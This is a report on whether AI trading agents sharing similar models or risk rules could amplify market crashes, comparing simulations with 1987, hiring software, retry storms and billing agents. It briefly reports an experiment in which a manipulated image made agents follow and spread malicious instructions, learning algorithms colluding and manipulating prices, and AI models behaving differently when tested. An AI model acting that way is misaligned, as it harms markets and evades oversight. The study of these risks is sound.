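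Giving agents different personalities can make a crash worse. Wang and Saxena told agents to act as buy-and-hold savers, momentum traders (who follow recent price trends), value investors, cautious retirees or day traders. This made DeepSeek agents somewhat safer in the larger crash but worse in the smaller one. It also made Luna agents sell, because the momentum traders among them now reacted to falling prices. With 400 Luna agents, the 9.2 per cent fall deepened to 12.7 per cent. In Hansen and Lee's trading game, by contrast, assigning roles hardly changed the models' decisions. Roles may matter more when they imply a rule about prices.

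### When the selling rule is separate from the model

Kohli simulates selling that takes place over days instead of minutes. His agents manage savings for many clients and together hold 5 per cent of the market in 20 large US stocks. A language model supplies each agent's opinion of the stocks, and a conventional program then checks the client's risk every day. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them hold fewer shares when prices swing more. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's holdings once the portfolio is 15 per cent below its peak.

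He first calculates how many independent opinions these clients really receive:

effective number = 1 / {(1 − h) × [r + (1 − r) × H]}.

In this formula, h is the part of an agent's view that is specific to the client, r is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is market concentration, the sum of the providers' squared market shares. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With r at 0.48 and h at 0.4, the effective number is 2.0, however many clients there are. It would rise only to 3.5 with infinitely many providers of equal size.

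The exact figure is very uncertain, because the correlation of 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues' small set of models and the value of h is an assumption. If 80 per cent of each view were specific to the client, the effective number would be about 6.

The agents have only two independent opinions among them, but this doesn't move the whole market much, because an agent that prefers one stock usually buys it by selling another. Shared opinions therefore mainly push individual stocks up or down. The risk rules can move the whole market because they make agents sell everything together. Kohli measures this danger by the size of the agent-caused five-day fall that is exceeded only 1 per cent of the time. That fall is 1.4 per cent when the agents hold 5 per cent of the market and 2.2 per cent when they hold 15 per cent.

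Agents make these falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as an older kind of automated adviser would if it had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month on a staggered schedule. Ordinary volatility barely changes: even when agents hold 15 per cent of the market, it is 19.7 per cent a year instead of 19.5, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

The table shows how each change affects the size of these rare falls.

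| Change | Effect on rare falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | no effect |
| Views 80% specific to the client instead of 40% | 6% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limit on agents' total daily trading when it is heavy | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rule | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The limit takes effect when the agents' trading reaches 20 per cent of a normal day's volume, and it then caps their trading at 10 per cent. It applies on about 15 per cent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 per cent when combined with varied settings and slower trading, because the agents then seldom sell enough at once to trigger it. The combination has no measurable cost to clients.

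The best remedy depends on the rule. If every agent has a volatility target, varied settings reduce the rare falls by 65 per cent. Slower trading reduces them by only 19 per cent, because all the agents still observe the same rise in volatility. If every agent has a drawdown rule, slower trading reduces the falls by 34 per cent. Varied settings have no clear effect, because clients who hold different amounts of shares already reach the 15 per cent threshold at different times.

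Kohli also replays real share prices with agents added. If they had held 10 per cent of the market in 2020, the 20 stocks' fall of about 40 per cent would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper. The three safeguards cut the extra fall to 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. The danger is greatest in a fast crash. In 2008, which was slower, the agents would have made the lowest point slightly higher, because they sold early and began to buy back before the market reached it.

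### How much of this follows from the assumptions?

The agents in Kohli's model sell together because he gave half of them a volatility target and three in ten a drawdown rule. These proportions are assumptions, and little is known about how many real AI advisers have such rules. The combined safeguards reduced the rare falls by 59 to 70 per cent under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions he tried, but every set kept the selling rules.

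The claim that shared opinions hardly affect the whole market also depends on the agents mostly comparing one stock with another. If every model told its clients to leave the stock market, agents without any risk rule would sell together too. One of his own tests gives some evidence of this. When all the providers' models became too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent, whether there were a few providers or ten equal ones.

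More providers did help when only one company's model was wrong, although they did nothing to reduce selling caused by common risk rules. An error at a provider with 80 per cent of the agents lowered the market by about 1.05 per cent, while the same error at one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19 per cent.

The 1987 crash is only a loose parallel. In the cascade theory, the insurers' own sales triggered most of the later ones, whereas most of the damage in Kohli's simulation comes from agents reacting at the same time to the same outside shock. The square-root price impact in his model keeps the feedback loop weak. Even if impact is linear, every agent follows a risk rule and the agents hold up to 20 per cent of the market, the estimated loop gain is only 0.06, which would multiply a fall by 1.06. A supervisor should still care about simultaneous selling, but stopping the loop would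 do little to reduce it.

Mixing models reduces the deeper crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation but has no effect in Kohli's model, because the two studies put the selling rule in different places. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the language model decides whether to sell, so replacing DeepSeek with Luna removes a seller. In Kohli's model, a separate program decides, and it sells just the same whichever company's model the client uses. A real agent could have both kinds of rule. The useful part to vary is the one that orders the sale.

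The two studies also differ on automatic selling after a loss. A stop-loss that sells all holdings after a 3 per cent loss destroys the first market, while a drawdown rule that sells half of them after a 15 per cent loss causes only moderate falls in the second. Kohli also limits the agents' trading in each stock to one day's normal volume and halts their selling if the market falls by 7 per cent in a day. These assumptions rule out the sudden collapse that Wang and Saxena found. In both studies slower selling is safer, and this conclusion does not depend on whether impact follows a straight line or a square root.

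### Speculators who exploit the sellers

Neither simulation includes traders who set out to profit from the agents' selling. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes joint experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which algorithms learned to do something similar. These algorithms use reinforcement learning and are not language models. Each one tries different actions and keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every market situation. If the entry for buying in a certain situation is $10 and the latest purchase there earned $20, an algorithm that gives new experience a weight of 10 per cent changes the entry to $11.

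The simplest algorithms learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which raised their joint profits and made prices less accurate. When the market had little random trading, they kept to this arrangement because if one of them traded too heavily, the price moved past a certain point and the others responded by trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits.

Algorithms that could plan ahead learned to manipulate the price. After good news, they pushed it above the share's value, which attracted investors who follow price trends, and then sold to them before the price fell back. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a summary of the joint work, Dou (2026) adds that the same strategy works by pushing the price down. Suppose speculators borrow shares and sell them at an average of $98, and trend followers react to the fall by selling until the price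 reaches $90. If the speculators then buy the shares back at an average of $93, they make $5 per share.

Such a plan is hard to sustain. Once the price is low, each speculator wants to buy back before the others push it up. If the price never falls far, the others have little means of punishing someone who left the plan early. The algorithms nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, and they destabilised the market when there were many trend followers. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann with the earlier result that rational speculators may amplify trend followers' trades, and derives a version for agents that learn.

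A portfolio insurer is a trend follower that sells as prices fall, using a published formula. In the Brady Commission's account of 1987, other traders sold ahead of the insurers, which was almost the same trade. Each trader could profit alone, so they did not need to coordinate. The evidence that traders sold ahead of the insurers is mixed.

The algorithms could learn by trial and error because they faced similar situations again and again. Crashes like that of 1987 are too rare for this, so trading algorithms are more likely to learn from small everyday trends or simulated crashes. If many AI agents came to sell predictably after price falls, they would give such algorithms frequent opportunities. Traders who anticipate the sales could also make the market safer by setting aside money to buy, as Grossman argued about portfolio insurance.

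Goldstein considers these results more reliable than laboratory experiments on people, because the algorithms cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. But the simulated market may still differ from a real one. The argument also does not apply to agents built on language models. Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in use.

### What regulators have proposed

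Some controls on automated orders already exist. As Wang and Saxena explain, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the European Union, a technical standard called RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them. These firms also need a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

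These rules would catch a program that tries to sell a thousand times more than it should. They are less suited to 400 agents that each sell 300 shares their client has paid for, because none of these orders exceeds a credit limit. The European kill function could stop them, but the agents might be spread over many firms, and somebody at each firm would have to use it in time.

Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI traders and found that none describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. The code for seven is public, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. They are research prototypes that do not send orders to a broker, so whoever connects them to a real account has to add the controls.

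The Bank of England has discussed the problem most openly. In an April 2026 letter reported by Insurance Journal (2026), it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it would test whether AI agents could herd and amplify a sell-off. In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents might increase volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which design features cause agents to herd.

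She raised three possible remedies: ensuring markets can withstand such selling, giving agents objectives that include the public interest, and introducing guardrails such as kill switches that limit or stop trading across the market. Under the second, an agent might avoid selling into a panic. Luna already does this based on prices alone, so it is possible, but a firm may not want its agent to hold back while competitors' agents sell.

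A market-wide kill switch would reach agents at every firm. If it stopped everyone, traders might sell earlier when they expected a halt, as they may with any circuit breaker. If it stopped only AI agents, regulators would first have to know which orders came from them, and Goldstein points out that researchers do not have such data.

By November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee's assessment that month also examined agents at different institutions that respond to similar information. Collusion needs a different remedy from herding. Competition authorities usually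 look for communication or intent, but Goldstein's algorithms had neither.

In June 2026 Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks had no kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

Kohli's limit on agents' total trading would require information that no single firm has. He proposes that each firm add up its clients' trades and combine the total with other firms' totals under encryption. A supervisor would see only the combined sum, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. In his simulations, the limit works as well with this noisy sum as with exact data when the sum covers 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise raises the share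 of trading days that trigger the limit by nearly 25 percentage points.

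## Does the lesson hold for AI agents outside markets?

Portfolio insurance was damaging in 1987 because the funds reacted to the same trigger, their selling strengthened that trigger, few outsiders could absorb the sales, and the funds sold faster than new buyers arrived. The table applies these four conditions to other settings where automated systems act alike. Of these, only overloaded computer services closely resemble the crash.

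| Case | Common trigger | Does the reaction strengthen it? | Who can absorb the reaction? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | The same application | No | Employers who judge differently | Weeks |
| Programs that repeat failed requests | A slow or broken service | Yes | Spare computers, if there are any | Seconds |
| Car chargers | The start of a cheap rate | Not with a fixed tariff | Reserve power stations | Seconds |
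| Billing and auditing agents | The same billing rules | Perhaps, through the other side's response | Staff who review disputed claims | Months |

### Hiring with the same software

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a more accurate algorithm can leave every employer worse off. In its basic model, two employers, in random order, each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each ranks the applicants using either its own judgement or an algorithm from the only vendor. Employers make independent mistakes when they use their own judgement, but they get identical rankings if they both use the algorithm.

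A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. An employer's own judgement ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. When either method fails, it ranks that applicant last.

| Methods | Chance that employer 1 hires the outstanding applicant | Chance that employer 2 does | Chance that either does |
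|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Only employer 1 uses the algorithm | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Employer 1 gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever employer 2 does. Once employer 1 has adopted it, employer 2 can raise its own chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 36 to 40 per cent by doing the same. Both then have a 40 per cent chance, down from 42 per cent before either adopted it, because an employer using the same ranking cannot find someone the other missed. The algorithm would have to find the outstanding applicant more than 84 per cent of the time to leave both better off.

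Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under one standard model of ranking errors, this trap exists for any set of applicants and any level of human accuracy, if the algorithm is more accurate than the humans by the right amount. The losses in their examples are small. In one, the two employers' hires are worth about 4 per cent less in total. In another, three employers choose among four applicants, and the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from zero to one. Under a different standard model of errors, sharing the algorithm does no harm.

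Later work is also fairly reassuring about the employers. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when employers respond strategically to the algorithm's output instead of following it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

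An applicant whom the software misjudges can still lose a great deal. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often the same people fail everywhere:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if failures were unrelated.

If two employers each reject half of the applicants and their decisions are unrelated, 25 per cent of applicants will be rejected by both. If 40 per cent are actually rejected by both, the measure is 40 divided by 25, or 1.6. The gap between unrelated and identical decisions grows with the number of employers. Ten unrelated employers who each reject half would all reject only about one applicant in a thousand, but ten with identical software and standards would all reject the same half.

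Bommasani and colleagues use hiring as an example but run their tests on other data, including US census and German credit records. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two groups' average accuracy was almost the same. Building on a shared general-purpose model had mixed effects. In a test with photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch had more failures in common than classifiers adapted from one shared model. The researchers suspect that the shared model's much broader training data kept the adapted classifiers from learning patterns peculiar to the celebrity photographs. So agents built on one model won't necessarily share more mistakes than agents built separately.

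Hiring software has a common trigger but no feedback loop, because one employer's rejection does not make another employer's software stricter. A loop could form if the software marked applicants down for long gaps between jobs, since each rejection lengthens the gap. That loop would take months to develop, and it would keep individuals out of work without causing the labour market to collapse.

### When every program tries again

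A program that gets no answer from a computer service within a set time often sends its request again. This is sensible for one program, but thousands of repeated requests can keep an overloaded service from recovering. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls this a retry storm.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle about 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief fault creates a queue, and answers begin to arrive after the senders have stopped waiting. Each sender tries again, so the load doubles to 560. The service now spends much of its time on requests that nobody is waiting for, and it stays overloaded after the original fault has gone. The paper cites a study of 22 self-sustaining failures like this at 11 organisations, which found that retries sustained more than half of them.

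All four conditions hold in a retry storm. As in Gennotte and Leland's model of the crash, the same outside conditions allow both a healthy state and a much worse one, and a small shock can tip the system from one to the other. A retry storm is in one respect more dangerous than portfolio insurance, because a program can repeat a request forever unless its designer sets a limit. The insurers could sell no more than the shares they covered, and in 1987 they sold only a fraction of those.

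GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing software code, had such an overload on 17 August 2026. According to its availability report for that month (GitHub, 2026), record traffic overwhelmed equipment in one data centre, partly because a component failed to add capacity automatically. A bug then made client programs repeat their requests too aggressively, which slowed the recovery of a service that GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, needs for access. Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* traces the bug to a widely used code editor. The outage lasted more than seven and a half hours. Service improved as soon as engineers shut down the saturated equipment and blocked the repeated requests. They then let traffic back in gradually.

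AI agents contributed more to the conditions for this outage than to the loop itself. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic software development. But the repeated requests in August came from a bug in ordinary software, not from agents deciding to retry.

The services that agents run on have the same weakness. In March, an authentication fault stopped users from starting sessions with Copilot's coding agent. GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot Coding Agent Sessions* (2026) reports that about 99 per cent of requests failed, with "significant retry amplification". When demand for ChatGPT exceeded capacity one morning in February, OpenAI switched off some automatic retries to keep them from making the overload worse (OpenAI, 2026).

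Random delays prevent disconnected programs from all reconnecting at once. Suppose a fault disconnects 60,000 programs from a service at the same moment. If each tries again after exactly ten seconds, the service receives 60,000 requests together, fails, and receives them all again ten seconds later. If each waits for a random time of up to a minute, about 1,000 requests arrive per second, which the service may be able to handle.

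Randomness spreads the retries out but doesn't reduce their number. In the earlier example, 280 new requests arrive each second, and if each leads to one retry, the average load is still 560 requests a second however randomly the retries arrive. Programs therefore also need to wait longer after each failure and eventually give up. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, splitting up and staggering orders likewise made crashes shallower but didn't stop the agents from selling.

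Computer services also use circuit breakers, which turn away some requests when a system shows signs of strain. When a GitHub database became overloaded on 26 August, it had no automatic circuit breaker, so engineers had to limit the traffic by hand. They set the limit slightly too high at first, and have since planned an automatic version. Halts probably work better in computer services than in share markets, because blocking repeated requests removes unnecessary work, whereas investors who cannot sell during a halt still want to sell afterwards.

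### Chargers that wait for the same cheap rate

Electricity suppliers offer cheap night rates to move demand away from the early evening. If a million electric cars with 7-kilowatt chargers all start charging when the cheap rate begins at midnight, the tariff creates a new peak. Demand jumps within seconds by 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

In Great Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to add a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. It must also be possible to raise the maximum to 30 minutes remotely. In the example, spreading the start times over ten minutes turns the jump into a rise of 0.7 gigawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond.

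The delay makes demand rise more slowly but doesn't lower the peak, because all million cars are still charging at ten past midnight. To lower the peak, the cars have to take turns. If each car needs two hours and the cheap rate lasts for six, three groups charging one after another would need only 2.3 gigawatts at any time.

A fixed tariff creates no loop, because the extra demand does not change the price. If the price follows demand, chargers that start when electricity is cheap raise the price, which gives some of them a reason to stop. They can still overshoot if they all respond equally strongly. For example, if the price changes every half hour, a million cars might start together in one period, drive up the price for the next, and then all stop. This is closer to the simulated traders who bought too heavily and pushed the price past its true value than to the one-way selling of 1987.

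More intelligent chargers would not necessarily solve the problem. An AI agent might foresee the rush at midnight and wait until two o'clock, but if a million agents reason the same way, the rush moves to two o'clock. Choosing starting times at random avoids the rush and needs no intelligence.

### Billing agents against auditing agents

In the US, hospitals and doctors send insurers coded bills for treatment, and the codes leave room for interpretation. Ross and colleagues sketch what might happen if AI agents worked on both sides. Hospitals' agents would write up treatment to maximise payment, and insurers' agents would look for reasons to refuse it. If the hospitals' agents were built on similar models, they would tend to find the same loopholes and inflate bills together. The insurers' agents would learn from those bills and refuse more claims together.

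For example, suppose a treatment is worth $100 and hospitals' agents learn to bill it at $120. Insurers' agents respond by cutting every such claim by a sixth, so the usual payment is still $100. But a hospital that honestly bills $100 now receives only $83, so it has to inflate its bills too to get the full $100. Both sides also spend more on preparing and disputing claims, and none of this shows up in the average payment.

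Each side's behaviour gives the other a reason to go further, which creates a feedback loop. Ross and colleagues suggest that better models could strengthen it, because they would find more ambiguities to exploit. In this loop two groups push in opposite directions, whereas in 1987 the portfolio insurers all sold. It would also be much slower, because the agents learn from claims that take weeks to settle, so regulators would have time to clarify the rules. The sketch contains no data, and Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether what they found in simulated markets also happens elsewhere.

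### The wider argument, and where the comparison fails

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that testing AI agents one at a time misses the risks that arise when many of them interact. They expect a small number of similar models to underlie many agents, which would share weaknesses and biases. They also expect competition to favour agents that act faster than people can supervise them. Their main example of a harmful loop among automated agents is the Flash Crash of 2010. They acknowledge that most research on such dynamics uses small, abstract games, and that they know of no chaotic behaviour of this kind in today's leading AI systems.

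The comparison with 1987 is weakest when the agents don't all affect and respond to a shared quantity, such as a price. In 1987, each portfolio insurer's sales lowered the share prices that the other insurers were responding to. If a thousand companies use the same AI agent to write contracts and it makes the same mistake in each, one company's mistake doesn't cause another's. The loop gain is zero, so the total harm is a thousand times the harm of one mistake. That can still be a lot, but it doesn't grow by itself, and there is no price to trigger a circuit breaker.

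Harm can also spread through messages between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image made an agent follow malicious instructions and pass them on to others. In simulations with up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if each affected agent passed the image to one new agent per step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. This resembles an epidemic more than a market crash. A shared model makes the spread worse, because an image that works on one agent also works on its copies.

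Whether a shared response eases or worsens the problem that triggered it can depend on spare capacity, as two GitHub incidents in August 2026 illustrate. On August 27, more than half of Copilot's requests to one AI model, Kimi K3, failed at the worst point. Users could keep working by switching to another model, with no reported harm to the other models. On August 6, a routine update briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the traffic that moved to the remaining sites overloaded them. A plan that sends every agent to the same backup therefore depends on that backup having enough capacity to serve them all.

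With one software update, a company that runs an AI model can change the behaviour of every agent built on it in a day. This has no close parallel in 1987, when pension funds abandoned portfolio insurance one by one in the weeks after the crash, each after its own discussions. An update can remove a dangerous habit that the agents share, such as repeating failed requests too quickly, but it can also introduce one to all of them, including those their owners had tested and found safe.

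Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing updates gradually, and suggest that regulators might have to stagger updates to the most important systems so that they don't all change together. With a gradual update, a new fault first appears in a few agents while the rest still behave as before. But corrections also arrive gradually, so a company that discovers dangerous behavior in agents already in use may have good reason to update them all at once.
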